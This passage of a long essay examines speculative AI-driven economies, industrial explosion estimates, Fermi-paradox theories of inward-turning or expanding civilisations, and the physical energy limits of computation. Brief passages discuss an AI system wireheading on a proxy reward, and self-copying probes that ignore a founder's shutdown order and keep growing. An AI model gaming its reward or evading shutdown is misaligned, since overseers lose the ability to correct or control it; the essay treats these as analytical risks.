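The economist Robin Hanson worked out a different AI economy in *The Age of Em* (2016). Its workers are "ems", short for emulations, which engineers make by scanning a human brain in fine detail and running a model of it on a computer. Hanson had sketched the idea in 2008 in *Economics Of The Singularity*, published in IEEE Spectrum. The first working em might cost billions of dollars, but copies would be cheap, so employers could train a few ems intensively and copy the best.

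Most ems work and relax in virtual settings. An em lawyer or manager doesn't need a body, and a beautiful virtual office uses little computing compared with running the em's brain. An em that thinks 1,000 times faster than a person would also find an ordinary human body far too slow, so Hanson suggested bodies a few millimetres tall for ems with physical jobs, since small limbs can move faster. Because ems have human minds, they still want rest and company, which virtual reality can supply.

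Their computers, however, would be packed close together. Signals can't travel faster than light, so an em running at 1,000 times human speed would wait what feels like at least 20 seconds for a reply from a colleague 3,000 kilometres away. At 30 kilometres, the wait would feel like a fifth of a second. Ems who need to talk to each other therefore want to be in the same city. In the IEEE Spectrum article, billions of them fit into the volume of a skyscraper and pay "astronomical rents that would exclude most humans". Tightly packed computers also produce a lot of heat, so the cities in the book depend on large cooling systems.

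Nearly all activity in this economy could be virtual, yet land in its cities would cost more than it does anywhere today. The cities might cover very little of the Earth, but the mines, factories and power stations that supplied them would need more room and would have to grow as fast as the population of ems. Hanson expected the economy to take between a week and a month to double, based on two earlier jumps, to farming and to industry, which had sped up growth by a factor of between 60 and 250. But dividing today's doubling time of about 15 years by those factors gives three weeks to three months, and two jumps are weak evidence of a pattern.

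Hanson's city may be a better guide to AI economies than his virtual offices. Fast AI systems that work together would gain from being close to each other, as ems do. But ems relax in virtual reality because they are copies of people. Today's AI agents do office work by exchanging text and code, without a virtual office. An economy of such agents might have as many servers as Hanson's but hardly any simulated worlds.

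### Factories that build factories

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, in *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), argued that physical production could also grow explosively. At first AI would direct human workers, which they thought could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. Robots would then replace those workers, and robot factories could copy themselves in about a year. Eventually, molecular-scale machines might copy themselves in days or weeks. This last stage depends on technology that nobody has, and the estimate of its speed is based partly on a comparison with living cells.

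A different method has since supported the estimate of about a year. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, used the American government's input-output tables, which record what each of 402 industries buys from all the others, and so the steel, electricity and machinery that go into each product. If robots replace the workers, an economy can make everything it uses and put whatever is left over towards expanding.

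Suppose one robot produces two tonnes of steel a year, a new robot takes two tonnes to build, and robots never wear out. If all the steel goes into new robots, their number doubles every year. If people take half the steel for other uses, the number of robots grows by 50% a year and doubles in about 20 months. Binder gets similar doubling times from the real tables, roughly a year if everything is reinvested and 20 months if half is. With construction delays included, the doubling time under full reinvestment is still well under two years. When half is reinvested, the goods people receive also double every 20 months.

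This economy would spend little on computing. Robots and computer chips make up a small fraction of its output, and Binder finds that even a tenfold rise in their cost would hardly change the growth rate. The rest is machinery, materials, energy and factories. The contrast with *GATE* arises partly because that model leaves out robots. The timing also differs, because *GATE*'s planner buys computing to automate work sooner, while Binder assumes that AI can already do everything a person can.

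Binder expects oil to be the resource that runs short, once the economy has grown several times over. Replacing fossil fuels with solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants would push the economy's doubling time towards two years. Minerals matter less to the growth rate because mining is only about 1% of output, and would still be only about 9% if it became ten times as expensive. Electricity is slower to expand because power stations need so much capital. In Binder's simulation of the build-out, which starts from today's economy, generation takes about four years to double and two more to double again.

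Land would quickly become a limit at these speeds. If industry and its power supply covered a thousandth of the world's land, they would cover all of it after ten doublings with unchanged methods. Taller factories and better solar panels could delay this, but using a tenth of the land would allow only three or four more doublings.

Getting started may be harder than the tables suggest. Denain and Rivière found that a factory can take as little as six to nine months to build in China but usually takes more than two years in the West. Humanoid robots also need precise gearboxes at their joints, and the world now makes only enough for about 500,000 humanoids a year. If demand rose sharply at the end of 2027, Denain and Rivière think the world could clearly make 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. Even at ten million a year, it would take a long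 time to make enough robots to replace the world's more than three billion workers. But they assume that people run the factories, and robots that helped build robots would speed this up.

The data-centre boom faces similar delays. Asianet Newsable reports shortages of memory chips, power equipment and advanced chip packaging, along with long waits for grid connections. According to TechRadar's *Power demands at AI data centers set to double by 2030*, renewable power projects take one to five years and transmission lines can take several times longer.

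Investors rushing to build robots would compete for some of the same equipment. Binder expects them to outbid everyone else for machinery and construction workers at first, so the prices of physical goods would rise before falling. People could notice a shortage of builders years before any shortage of land.

The yearly doubling is best understood as the maximum growth rate for American production methods of 2017. Better methods could raise it. Reaching it requires AI that can do every job, robots that the AI can control well, and owners who reinvest nearly everything. Today people consume about four-fifths of what the economy produces. Binder replies that the supply of workers limits growth today, so extra factories would stand empty, and that robots remove this limit. That explains why owners could reinvest far more, but whether they would depends on what they want the factories for.

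### Machines as customers

In his 2016 essay *Ascended Economy?*, the blogger Scott Alexander imagined an economy whose factories serve no one's purposes. His example starts with a company that makes batteries for electric cars. The company replaces its inventor, workers and chief executive with software and robots, because each change raises profits. An automated investment fund then buys the company. Eventually it sells batteries only for lorries that carry raw materials between other automated companies. Such an economy could open mines, build railways and show every outward sign of growth, with no person as the final customer in any chain of sales.

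Alexander illustrated the idea with two companies. One mines steel and accepts mining robots as payment, while the other makes mining robots and accepts steel. They could keep trading and growing forever. The steel and robots in the doubling example would work the same way if people stopped taking their half.

He doubted that such a loop would form except by accident. The first companies had to sell to people, the next could sell to those companies, and so on, so every chain of customers should lead back to somebody who wants something. Ownership works the same way, because people own the funds that own companies. But he worried that if each of a hundred companies in a chain serves the next one slightly badly, the last may do something no person would have asked for. One of his readers thought consumers were the only part of the economy AI couldn't replace, because a few million very rich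 people would go on spending even if most people became obsolete as workers.

People and AI systems would influence what the economy produces in proportion to the money they have. Alexander gave the example of a charity run by software that has a built-in goal of increasing mathematics research and holds 0.1% of the economy's money. It would direct about 0.1% of the economy, and people would direct the rest.

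That share could become large. Suppose the software saves everything and its wealth doubles every year, while people consume half of their output and their wealth doubles every 20 months. The software would own half of the economy after 24 years. Growth that fast would hit physical limits long before then, so 24 years is not a forecast, but even with slower growth, whoever saves more would own a growing share. People could prevent this by taxing such funds or barring them from owning property. A charity that paid for mathematics instead of saving everything would also grow more slowly.

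People could also own everything and still end up with something close to Alexander's economy. Binder expects countries and companies to reinvest most of their output to keep up with one another. If one country uses its steel for robots and another uses it for kitchens, the first soon has the larger industry and can build more weapons. Each country might prefer kitchens, but only if the other chose them too. This competition could happen even if no AI system had goals of its own.

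The division of capital would then depend on what the buyers wanted. The mathematics charity would want computers and power stations to run them. Rival states would want drones and the factories that make them, and would pay for simulation where it improved a design or a battle plan. A fund that wanted only to grow would buy whichever asset had the highest return, which might be a data centre one year and a copper mine the next. People would still want much physical output. Binder estimates that giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times what the world produces now.

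All of these buyers would bid for the same land. Restrepo argues that workers as a group can't lose from AI, because some of them could always set up a zone without it and live as before. He concedes that the argument fails if the zone has to compete with the AI economy for other scarce inputs. He answers that total income from wages, land and similar resources would still rise, and that people own the land. But people who own no land could still lose.

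## Does evolution lead intelligent life to turn inward?

How an economy divides its capital depends on what its owners want, and some writers think evolution determines what they want in the long run. They expect intelligent life anywhere to end up living in a small space and occupied with its own computations. Most of them proposed this to explain why we see no sign of other civilisations, a puzzle known as the Fermi paradox. *Against the Empire* (Ćirković, 2008) cites figures showing that the typical rocky planet in our galaxy is about 1.8 billion years older than Earth, so other civilisations have had plenty of time to spread.

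### Smart's transcension hypothesis

John Smart's hypothesis draws on a distinction in biology between evolution and development. Evolution, as Smart uses the word, is experimental and unpredictable, and it produces variety. Development is conservative and convergent, like an embryo's growth into an adult. Identical twins differ in countless small ways, but both go through puberty and old age at about the same time. Smart thinks the universe has processes of both kinds. Civilisations would differ in their science and experience, but they would all pass through the same stages and turn inward in the later ones.

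Smart calls the trend behind this STEM compression, after space, time, energy and matter. Vidal (2008), in *The Future of Scientific Simulations*, describes it as a tendency to do ever more with ever less of them. For example, a phone outperforms a room-sized computer of the 1960s. *The transcension hypothesis* extends the trend until civilisations arrive at "a black-hole-like destination", and gives several reasons why they would want to go there. Extremely dense matter might make an ideal computer. Time near a black hole passes slowly compared with the rest of the universe, so a civilisation there could reach the far future quickly by its own clocks. Civilisations might also merge there, and perhaps produce new universes. Nobody has tested any of these uses.

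Something can be very dense and still use a great deal of matter. Squeezing the Earth into a black hole less than two centimetres across would still use up the whole Earth. STEM compression is also about the resources needed for each computation, so total resource use can still rise, as it has in data centres.

An embryo develops reliably because it inherits instructions that natural selection tested on a vast number of earlier embryos. For the comparison with the universe to hold, universes would also have to reproduce, pass on their properties, and leave more offspring if they contained intelligent life. Smart accepts this and points out that several cosmologists think our universe does replicate, but we have observed only one universe. Without evidence of such selection, there is little reason to treat civilisations that stay in ordinary space as rare "developmental failures", as the 2012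 paper does.

A reader of Smart's 2021 essay objected that culture, rather than development, determines how people behave as adults. Smart replied that old people are more predictable than young ones in every culture. That may be true, but people inherit their pattern of development from their ancestors, and a civilisation may not have ancestors in the relevant sense. Smart also admitted that there is "little science today to prove or disprove" his belief that machine life is inevitable and will be more ethical than we are.

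He did propose tests. If transcension is universal, every civilisation's stray radio and television signals should stop as it turns inward, and the visible signs of its planet should later disappear. Older civilisations should also have left a ring in the inner part of the galaxy where planets with signs of life are unusually scarce.

Neither result would be clear evidence of transcension. A civilisation would also go quiet if it switched to cables or died out. Exploding stars are more common towards the centre of the galaxy, which could make planets with life scarcer there anyway. Astronomers have not yet confirmed signs of life on any planet but ours, so nobody can draw the map yet. The strongest evidence against the hypothesis would be an old civilisation spread across many stars, although Smart could explain one or two as the rare failures he allows for.

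### Chaisson's energy rate density

Part of the case for an inward trend relies on energy rate density, a measure from the astrophysicist Eric Chaisson. It is the energy that flows through a system each second, divided by the system's mass. The table shows Vidal's approximate values, converted from ergs per second per gram to watts per kilogram.

| System | Watts per kilogram |
|---|---|
| Star | 0.0001 |
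| Planet | 0.01 |
| Plant | 0.1 |
| Human body | 1 |
| Human brain | 10 |
| Microprocessor | 1,000,000 |

Per gram, a person uses about 10,000 times as much power as a star. The systems appear roughly in the order they arose, and Vidal concludes that complexity has recently risen faster than exponentially.

These values depend heavily on where we draw a system's boundary. The figure for planets makes sense only for a thin outer layer, such as the air and the upper ocean. Dividing the sunlight Earth absorbs by the mass of the whole planet gives a value thousands of times lower than a star's. The microprocessor's value is for the bare chip. A server that weighs 20 kilograms and draws 1,000 watts uses 50 watts per kilogram, only five times the brain's value. A hair dryer that weighs half a kilogram and draws 1,500 watts has 300 times the brain's value.

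Energy rate density also fits poorly with STEM compression. A high value means that a lot of energy flows through each kilogram, not that each computation needs little energy. If engineers redesign a chip to do the same work with half the power and the same mass, its energy rate density falls by half.

The series from stars to plants to chips gives us little reason to expect another step, let alone a final one at a black hole, because no single mechanism raised the value from one to the next. A star shines because gravity compresses it, a plant lives by photosynthesis, and a chip runs on mains electricity. Extending a trend does sometimes produce good forecasts, as it did for decades with the number of transistors on a chip, but those chips came from one industry, in which each generation built on the last and competitors had a steady reason to improve. Vidal uses the same figures in arguing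 for a different forecast, in which intelligent life makes a new universe to escape the death of this one.

### Ćirković's compact civilisations

Ćirković argued for compact civilisations without relying on a cosmic programme of development. He compared two deliberately extreme models, an "empire-state" that spreads from star to star to draw on ever more space, and a "city-state" that stays near its home star and concentrates on making better use of what it has. He expected real civilisations to be a mixture of the two, but closer to the city-state.

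Ćirković's main argument was that he expected the urge to colonise to fade along with biology. Living things fill new territory because natural selection favoured ancestors that left many descendants, but uploaded minds or robots would have no genes to pass on. He also thought that beings who wanted their surroundings to match their wishes would prefer digital ones, because software is much easier to reshape than matter.

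Expansion would also make a civilisation less efficient. Messages take longer to cross a larger territory, and noise and limited bandwidth further hinder communication. A reply from a colony ten light-years away would take at least 20 years from the time the question was sent. A civilisation also wouldn't have to leave when its star ran out of fuel. Fusion turns less than 1% of a star's mass into usable energy, and Ćirković estimated that the dead star's gravitational field could supply at least ten times more.

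The delay is a good reason not to run distant colonies as parts of one mind or government, but a weaker reason not to found them, since a colony can look after itself. The argument about motives has a similar weakness, because selection works on anything that copies itself and passes on its traits, with or without genes. Ćirković himself notes that digital beings would be easy to copy.

Even his city-state would be enormous by our standards. His advanced civilisations use all the energy of their home planetary system, possibly bring in material from neighbouring systems, and keep watch on the galaxy with small probes. People living on a planet in such a system would care more about how much sunlight the civilisation left them than about whether it colonised other stars.

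### Miller's artificial rewards

The psychologist Geoffrey Miller suggested in *Runaway consumerism explains the Fermi Paradox* (2006) that we haven't heard from aliens because they "just get addicted to computer games". An evolved mind can't pursue reproductive success directly, so it follows cues that used to go with it, such as the taste of energy-rich food or the sight of an attractive mate. Technology can often produce the cue more easily than the real thing. A fizzy drink tastes sweet and costs less than fresh juice, and watching a television series about friends takes less effort than having friends. Miller thought most intelligent species would gradually put more into such pleasures and less into raising children, until they died out.

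He noted, as evidence that the change had begun on Earth, that the companies receiving the most patents were electronics firms such as IBM, Canon and Samsung rather than Boeing. But those firms sell physical products such as printers, chips and memory. Americans spend more time on games and computers than in 2003, but still well under an hour a day. Falling birth rates fit his account better, though people also have fewer children because of contraception, longer education and expensive housing.

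Something similar could happen to an AI system whose training rewarded a signal that merely correlated with success. It might wirehead, losing interest in everything except keeping the signal going. Miller's species die out because they neglect reproduction, but an AI system would not have this weakness if it could protect its hardware indefinitely.

Miller also raised the main objection to his own theory. If some lineages inherit more self-control, they will resist the temptation and keep having children while the others die out. He expected "practical-minded breeders" to inherit the Earth, so in his account selection eventually ends the inward turn.

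### Why a few expanding systems could matter most

The same objection applies to Smart and Ćirković. If nearly every system turns inward but a few keep growing, the few eventually hold most of the resources.

Suppose 1,000 AI systems have one unit of resources each. Of these, 990 turn inward and keep exactly what they have, while the other ten double their holdings every period.

| Doublings | Held by 990 inward-turning systems | Held by 10 growing systems | Growing systems' share |
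|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 990 | 10 | 1% |
| 5 | 990 | 320 | 24% |
| 7 | 990 | 1,280 | 56% |
| 10 | 990 | 10,240 | 91% |
| 20 | 990 | 10,485,760 | 99.99% |

After 20 doublings, 99% of the systems are still turned inward, but they hold almost none of the resources. Whether this world counts as inward-looking therefore depends on whether we measure it by systems or by resources.

Making the growing systems rarer only delays the result. If one system in a million grows, it needs 20 doublings instead of seven to hold more than half. If inward-turning systems also grow, but more slowly, the faster-growing 1% overtake them after a time of ln(99)/(g − h), where g and h are the two growth rates, and this time is long only when the rates are nearly equal.

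A growing system might also turn inward later, as Smart would expect. Suppose that after each doubling, systems holding a tenth of the growing systems' resources stop growing. The growing systems' share of the total then settles at about 80%. If systems holding half the resources stop each time, the growing systems are always left with their original ten units. So inward turning could outweigh selection if it were common enough at every stage of growth. But the systems that stopped would keep what they had gathered, so the total in use would still rise.

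Doubling can't go on forever in space, because no probe travels faster than light. Olson (2015), in *Homogeneous cosmology with aggressively expanding civilizations*, modelled expansion under this limit, using the mathematics of bubbles that form and grow when a substance changes phase. In the model, civilisations appear at random places and send out probes that copy themselves from material they collect. Each civilisation's territory is a sphere that grows at a constant speed until it meets another. The civilisation starts using the matter in a region some time after the probes have passed.

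In Olson's standard scenario, probes travel at half the speed of light and local matter comes into use 100 million years after they pass. Only about one expanding civilisation appears every billion years in a volume as large as 100,000 superclusters of galaxies, yet such civilisations would already have filled about 88% of the universe. Olson chose these values to get convenient timescales and doesn't claim they are likely. The model allows nearly all advanced life to turn inward, because life that doesn't expand takes up too little space to obstruct the civilisations that do.

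In this model, how fast civilisations expand matters more than how many there are, because the volume each one fills grows with the cube of its radius. A civilisation that expands ten times faster fills 1,000 times the volume in the same time, so fast expanders can be 1,000 times rarer and still fill as much of the universe.

All this depends on technology that nobody has. Olson argues that if self-copying probes work, expansion requires only one probe from its founders, and a single careless AI project could start it by accident. Ćirković doubted that interstellar expansion would ever require so little. If he is right, the selection argument is much weaker for expansion between stars. Within one planetary system, where distances are short, expansion needs much less advanced machines.

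### Could other systems stop them?

In the example with 1,000 systems, the 990 do nothing while the other 10 grow. The 990 might instead agree to ban expansion and enforce the ban. Ćirković mentions Parkinson's proposal that efficient city-states could contain would-be empire builders nearby.

Enforcement would be easier on one planet than between stars. Suppose a civilisation launches probes in all directions at half the speed of light. Neighbours 50 light-years away would see the launch 50 years later, when the probes had already travelled 25 light-years. Ships of the same speed could meet the probes coming towards them but would never catch those heading the other way. To stop those, the enforcers would need equipment already in place throughout the region, so they would have to expand too, even if they kept the equipment small.

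Competition could also end because one system gains control of everything within reach. Bostrom calls a single decision-maker at the highest level a "singleton". A singleton that preferred to turn inward could do so without losing ground to rivals, provided it kept its own copies from drifting towards other goals. This is a serious reply for AI on Earth, where one system might get far ahead of the others. It is a weaker explanation for an empty galaxy, since civilisations that arose separately would each need a singleton with the same preference. A singleton might also want to watch distant regions for future rivals.

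Established systems could also defend themselves. Olson assumes that nobody can take over a region once a civilisation has filled it, because every expander has already reached the limits of technology. But the 990 systems in the example kept everything they had and still ended up with a tiny share, because the others grew by claiming unused resources, without attacking anyone.

Defence would protect an inward-looking majority's share only if that majority had claimed most of the resources first. In Olson's standard scenario, the earliest civilisations end up with several hundred times as much volume as one that starts today. A civilisation could therefore expand first, secure its borders and then turn inward.

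### Backups among the stars

In *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (June 2026), the independent researcher Ivliev argues that a civilisation could devote itself to computation and still want backup copies of itself elsewhere. The paper responds to a 2026 article by Sergey Popov, who thought rational AI advisers would talk civilisations out of galactic expansion because the motives for it are mostly prestige and romance. Ivliev agrees about prestige but replies that what is rational depends on one's goals, and that survival is also a goal.

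His condition for sending backups is

pV > c,

where p is the chance per billion years of a disaster that would destroy a civilisation living in one place, V is the value the civilisation puts on its long-term survival, and c is the cost of the backup programme as a fraction of its energy budget. If p is 1% and the civilisation values survival as much as its whole energy budget, backups are worthwhile as long as they take less than 1% of that budget.

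The energy needed could be far lower. A 10-kilogram probe moving at 1% of the speed of light has 12.5 gigawatt-hours of kinetic energy, about what a square kilometre of sunlight near Earth delivers in nine hours. Ivliev imagines sending one probe to each of the roughly 10,000 stars within 100 light-years, launching one a year. Together, the probes would have about 125 terawatt-hours of kinetic energy, around a quarter of what the world's data centres used in 2025. This leaves out the energy needed to build the probes and slow them down at their destinations, but even 1,000 times as much energy would be a small amount for a civilisation that used much of its star's light.

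According to Ivliev, the argument fails only if the chance of a local disaster is zero or the civilisation places no value on its long-term future. It can also fail in other ways, because the formula assumes that a backup would prevent the loss. If a backup would prevent only a fraction q of the loss, the condition becomes pqV > c. A flaw in an AI system's goals would be copied into every backup, so q would be close to zero for the disaster that flaw caused. A system that cares only about its own continued experience may not count a distant copy as survival. The backup might also become a rival, which would add to c.

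This last risk connects backups to the selection argument. Ivliev expects each successful probe to build two or three more from local materials, which would produce between a million and a billion sites within a few million years. He wants the founders to limit the copying and keep the power to shut sites down. But a shutdown order takes a century to travel 100 light-years, and any site that ignored it could keep growing.

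### Searches for waste heat

Large-scale expansion should be visible from far away. Astronomers often classify civilisations on Nikolai Kardashev's scale, in which a Type II civilisation uses the whole energy output of a star and a Type III civilisation uses that of a galaxy. If a civilisation surrounded a star with collectors and ran machines on the power, the machines would eventually give off all that energy as heat, so the star would look dim in visible light and unusually bright in the infrared.

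This affects Ćirković's claim that efficient civilisations are nearly invisible. He compares them to cities with well-designed street lamps, which don't waste light on the sky. Efficiency can reduce stray light and radio signals, but a civilisation that uses all of its star's energy has to get rid of all of it as heat. A civilisation could avoid detection by using little energy, or by radiating at a very low temperature, since cold objects glow at wavelengths most surveys don't cover.

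The largest search of galaxies, G-HAT, used data from NASA's WISE infrared satellite. Roger Griffith and colleagues reported in 2015 that they had examined about 100,000 galaxies, roughly 1,000 times as many as the only earlier search of this kind. They found none that turned more than 85% of its starlight into mid-infrared heat. Fifty were bright enough in the infrared to be turning more than half of their starlight into heat, but dust warmed by young stars can make a galaxy just as bright, as it does in Arp 220.

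In 2024, Matías Suazo and colleagues checked about five million stars within roughly 1,000 light-years for the infrared glow of partial shells. Seven small red stars passed all their tests. Another team soon found radio sources close to three of the seven, which suggests that the extra infrared light came from dusty galaxies far behind those stars.

These results make it unlikely that civilisations commonly take over whole galaxies and use most of the starlight. They provide much less evidence about smaller projects. Five million stars is at most about one in 20,000 of the stars in our galaxy, and a civilisation that used 5% of a galaxy's light would be hard to tell from ordinary dust. None of the surveys could detect Ivliev's 10-kilogram probes.

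### Two explanations for an empty sky

We should see no galaxies full of waste heat if all advanced civilisations turn inward and use little energy, or if there are no other civilisations. Surveys that find no such galaxies therefore don't favour either explanation over the other. Ivliev mentions work by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord, who found that we know too little about the origin of life to be surprised if we are alone.

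The explanations are no longer equal if some civilisations might expand. Suppose each has a 1% chance of expanding visibly, and they decide independently. With 100 civilisations close enough for us to notice, the chance that none has expanded is about 37%. With 10,000 it is practically zero. So if civilisations are common, inward turning can explain what we see only if almost every one turns inward. Smart's developmental programme would produce that uniformity, because civilisations would not be deciding independently, but there is little evidence for such a programme. The explanation that civilisations are absent or very rare doesn't require such uniformity.

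*If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson et al., 2021) puts numbers on a related argument. Moore (2022) reviewed it as a significant advance on the Fermi paradox. The paper distinguishes loud civilisations, which expand and visibly change what they occupy, from quiet ones. In its model, humanity appeared early in the universe's history because loud civilisations will later fill the places where others could have arisen. If loud civilisations start out quiet, we should expect even one other quiet civilisation to have ever existed in our galaxy only if fewer than about one in 10,000 quiet civilisations become loud.

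An empty sky isn't conclusive evidence against expansion either, because a civilisation that expands fast arrives soon after its light does. In one of Olson's scenarios, probes travel at 94% of the speed of light and civilisations begin using matter 800 million years after the probes pass. They would have filled 98.8% of the universe by now, yet observers in 97.5% of the remaining space, possibly including us, could see no sign of them.

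Searches within the solar system might separate the explanations better. Ivliev recommends looking for small, inactive objects on the Moon, on asteroids and in stable orbits. Finding even one alien probe there would mean that at least one other civilisation has existed and sent something outward. Finding nothing would count against quiet expansion, but only to the extent that the search could have detected such small objects.

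## How much matter and energy does simulated activity need?

A civilisation that shifted to simulated activity would still give off heat, and the amount would depend on how much energy each step of its computing used. Present chips use far more energy than the Landauer limit, the physical minimum for erasing a bit, so large savings are possible. A rebound effect could cancel those savings if greater efficiency led the civilisation to do more computing.

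### The least heat for erasing a bit

The physicist Rolf Landauer of IBM published the Landauer limit in 1961. It follows from the second law of thermodynamics, which says that total entropy never falls. The entropy of a system is k ln W, where W is the number of equally likely states it might be in and k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. A memory cell that might hold either a 0 or a 1 has two possible states. Once a computer resets it to 0, it has only one. The cell's entropy falls from k ln 2 to zero, so the surroundings have to gain at least k ln 2. At temperature T, this means releasing heat of at least

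E = kT ln 2.

At 300 kelvin, a warm room, E is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. One joule could pay for erasing about 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits.

Most computers erase information all the time, even when nobody deletes a file. Quanta Magazine's *How Can AI Researchers Save Energy?* (2025) gives the example of a computer that adds 2 and 2 and keeps only the 4. The computer then has no record of whether it started with 2 and 2 or with 1 and 3.

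Refrigerating the computer doesn't reduce the minimum energy needed to erase a bit. Erasing a bit at temperature T_c releases as little as kT_c ln 2 of heat, but even a perfect refrigerator needs work to move that heat into warmer surroundings at T_h. Together, erasure and refrigeration take at least kT_h ln 2, the same as without the refrigerator, so only colder surroundings would lower the minimum.

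### Where the energy goes in present chips

*Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) collects typical figures for the energy used by CMOS, the technology used in nearly all present chips. The table compares these figures with the Landauer limit. A femtojoule is 10⁻¹⁵ joules.

| Operation | Femtojoules | Multiple of the Landauer limit for one bit |
|---|---|---|
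| Switching a logic gate | 0.1–100 | 35,000–35 million |
| One 16-bit arithmetic operation | 150 | 52 million |
| Sending a bit across a chip | 600 | 210 million |
| Reading a bit from main memory | 5,000 | 1.7 billion |
| Sending a bit to another chip | 1,000–10,000 | 350 million–3.5 billion |

Moving one bit across a chip takes more energy than an arithmetic operation, because a wire has to be charged before it can carry a signal. A modern chip contains kilometres of wire, and the charge that each centimetre holds at a given voltage has hardly changed in 15 years. Charging one millimetre to 0.7 volts wastes about 50 femtojoules, and discharging it wastes the same amount again. Transistors have shrunk and take less energy to switch than they used to, so wires now probably account for most of the energy.

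Storing bits reliably also takes more energy. A chip stores a bit behind an energy barrier of height E, and random heat can push it across with a probability of roughly e^(−E/kT). If E is only kT ln 2, that probability is one half, which makes the bit useless. An error rate of one in 10¹⁵ needs a barrier about 50 times as high. Conventional chips then discard all the energy they used to hold the bit.

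Cannell and a critic disagreed on LessWrong about whether wires have to waste energy. Cannell had claimed that the human brain is close to the thermodynamic limits on computation, partly because reliable bits and wiring need so much energy. *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* replied that a computer could in principle recover the energy that holds a bit in place, and that moving a bit has no minimum energy requirement. For example, a hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using energy. Cannell answered that he had meant conventional computers, the only kind anybody knows how to build at scale, and agreed that he should have said so each time. Both positions seem right if his claim is limited to conventional computers. Energy loss in wires is a very stubborn engineering problem, but no law of physics makes it unavoidable.

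Ho and colleagues estimated that conventional chips could become at most about 200 times as efficient as the H100, a leading AI chip of 2023. That estimate is uncertain by roughly a factor of five in either direction. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* estimates that AI hardware improves by about 40% a year. At that pace, a 200-fold gain would take about 16 years.

### Computing without erasing

Going much further would require reversible computing, in which a computer avoids erasing information by using only steps that can be undone. Landauer thought this impractical because the machine would have to keep a record of every step and would soon fill its memory. In 1973 his colleague Charles Bennett showed how to avoid this problem. The computer runs the calculation forwards, copies the answer, and then runs backwards to undo the records, leaving only the original input and the answer.

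This takes twice as long, and the memory still has to hold all the records until the computer starts undoing its steps. Bennett and others later found ways to use less memory by taking more time. If a calculation has a million steps and each leaves one record, the simple method takes two million steps and needs room for a million records. The computer could instead divide the work into 1,000 blocks of 1,000 steps, keep one checkpoint per block, and undo the other records before starting the next block. Afterwards it works back through the blocks to remove the checkpoints. This takes four million steps, but if a checkpoint is no larger than a record, the computer needs room for only about 2,000 records and checkpoints in total.

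Reversible logic saves little in an ordinary circuit, since the circuit still dumps its charge at every step. The engineering remedy is adiabatic switching, which raises and lowers the voltage gradually so that most of the charge flows back to the power supply. Thornton (2026), in *RENESIS*, gives the energy lost in each operation as approximately

E(t) = (RC/t)CV² + E₀ + Pt,

where t is the time taken to raise the voltage, R is the resistance, C is the capacitance, and V is the voltage. E₀ is a fixed loss from imperfect components and P is the power that leaks away all the time. If t is 100 times RC, the first term is a hundredth of CV². An abrupt switch loses half of CV², so the gradual one loses a fiftieth as much. Going slower helps until leakage takes over, and the best speed is where the first and last terms are equal.

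Thornton also explains why reversibility matters long before chips get near the Landauer limit. An adiabatic circuit that erases a bit has no path for returning that bit's charge, so it loses the full switching energy, which in present technology is about a million times kT ln 2.

Most adiabatic designs carry every signal on a pair of wires, which roughly doubles the number of devices. They also need several carefully timed power supplies that waste little energy themselves, and they run slowly. Because AI work divides well among many processors, an operator could make up for the slower speed with more chips. Ten times as many chips, each running at a tenth of the speed, would do the same work with about a tenth of the power, if leakage and the fixed loss were small. Reversible computing would therefore use less energy but need more equipment.

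Prototypes have so far achieved much less than the theory allows. Kahn (2025) reported in May that the British start-up Vaire expected its technology to halve the electricity for many computations, a claim nobody outside the company had verified. In August 2025 Vaire tested a chip, Ice River, that used about 30% less energy than a regular chip for the same computation, according to Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy*. Michael Frank, who worked on reversible chips at MIT in the 1990s and is now at Vaire, calls Ice River the first chip to combine reversible logic with an on-chip power supply that recycles energy. Vaire's co-founder Hannah Earley told eeNews Europe that the company kept the logic on its first test chip simple, mainly shift registers and adders. An AI accelerator is far more complicated. Design software is also immature. Thornton found few tools that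 could turn an ordinary circuit into an adiabatic one, and none that aimed directly at saving energy, so he wrote RENESIS. He doesn't expect general-purpose adiabatic processors, but thinks adiabatic circuits could be useful for repetitive arithmetic.

Even a perfect reversible computer would have to erase some information, because random faults add unwanted information that error correction must remove. An AI system that keeps observing the world also receives new data, which it has to store or discard. A closed simulation with fixed rules would need fewer erasures, so simulations run for their own sake may gain more from reversible computing than those run for some other purpose.

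### How many simulated minds could run on 1% of the sunlight?

The mind is probably the most demanding part of a simulated life. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, consulted more than 30 experts and compared several methods of estimating how many arithmetic operations per second would be enough to perform tasks as well as a brain. The method he trusted most, which estimates the computation needed to reproduce what neurons and synapses do, gave between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ operations per second. Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ would be enough, and gave less than a 10% chance that matching the brain takes more than 10²¹. He stressed that neuroscientists have no consensus on this, and that a machine would also need enough memory and the right software, which may be very hard to create.

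For present hardware, NVIDIA advertises 1.6 × 10²⁰ 16-bit operations per second from a 100-megawatt site full of its Vera Rubin systems. That is 1.6 × 10¹² operations per joule at the peak rate, which real sites don't sustain.

The energy used by a machine near the Landauer limit depends on how many bits it erases per operation. Ho and colleagues estimated that a very efficient chip would switch between 30 and 3,000 transistors for a 4-bit operation. The geometric mean of that range is 300, and a 16-bit multiplication needs about 16 times as many. The table therefore assumes 5,000 erasures per operation. It also assumes a temperature of 300 kelvin and no other energy losses.

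About 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight reach the Earth's surface, according to Centauri Dreams' *Cloud Computing at Astronomical Scales* (2021). If solar panels caught 1% of it and turned a fifth of that into electricity, they would supply 200 terawatts, about 3,600 times what data centres used in 2025.

| Operations per second per mind | Power per mind, current system | Minds on 200 TW, current system | Power per mind, near Landauer limit | Minds on 200 TW, near Landauer limit |
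|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 6 W | 32 trillion | 0.14 mW | 1.4 × 10¹⁸ |
| 10¹⁵ | 625 W | 320 billion | 14 mW | 1.4 × 10¹⁶ |
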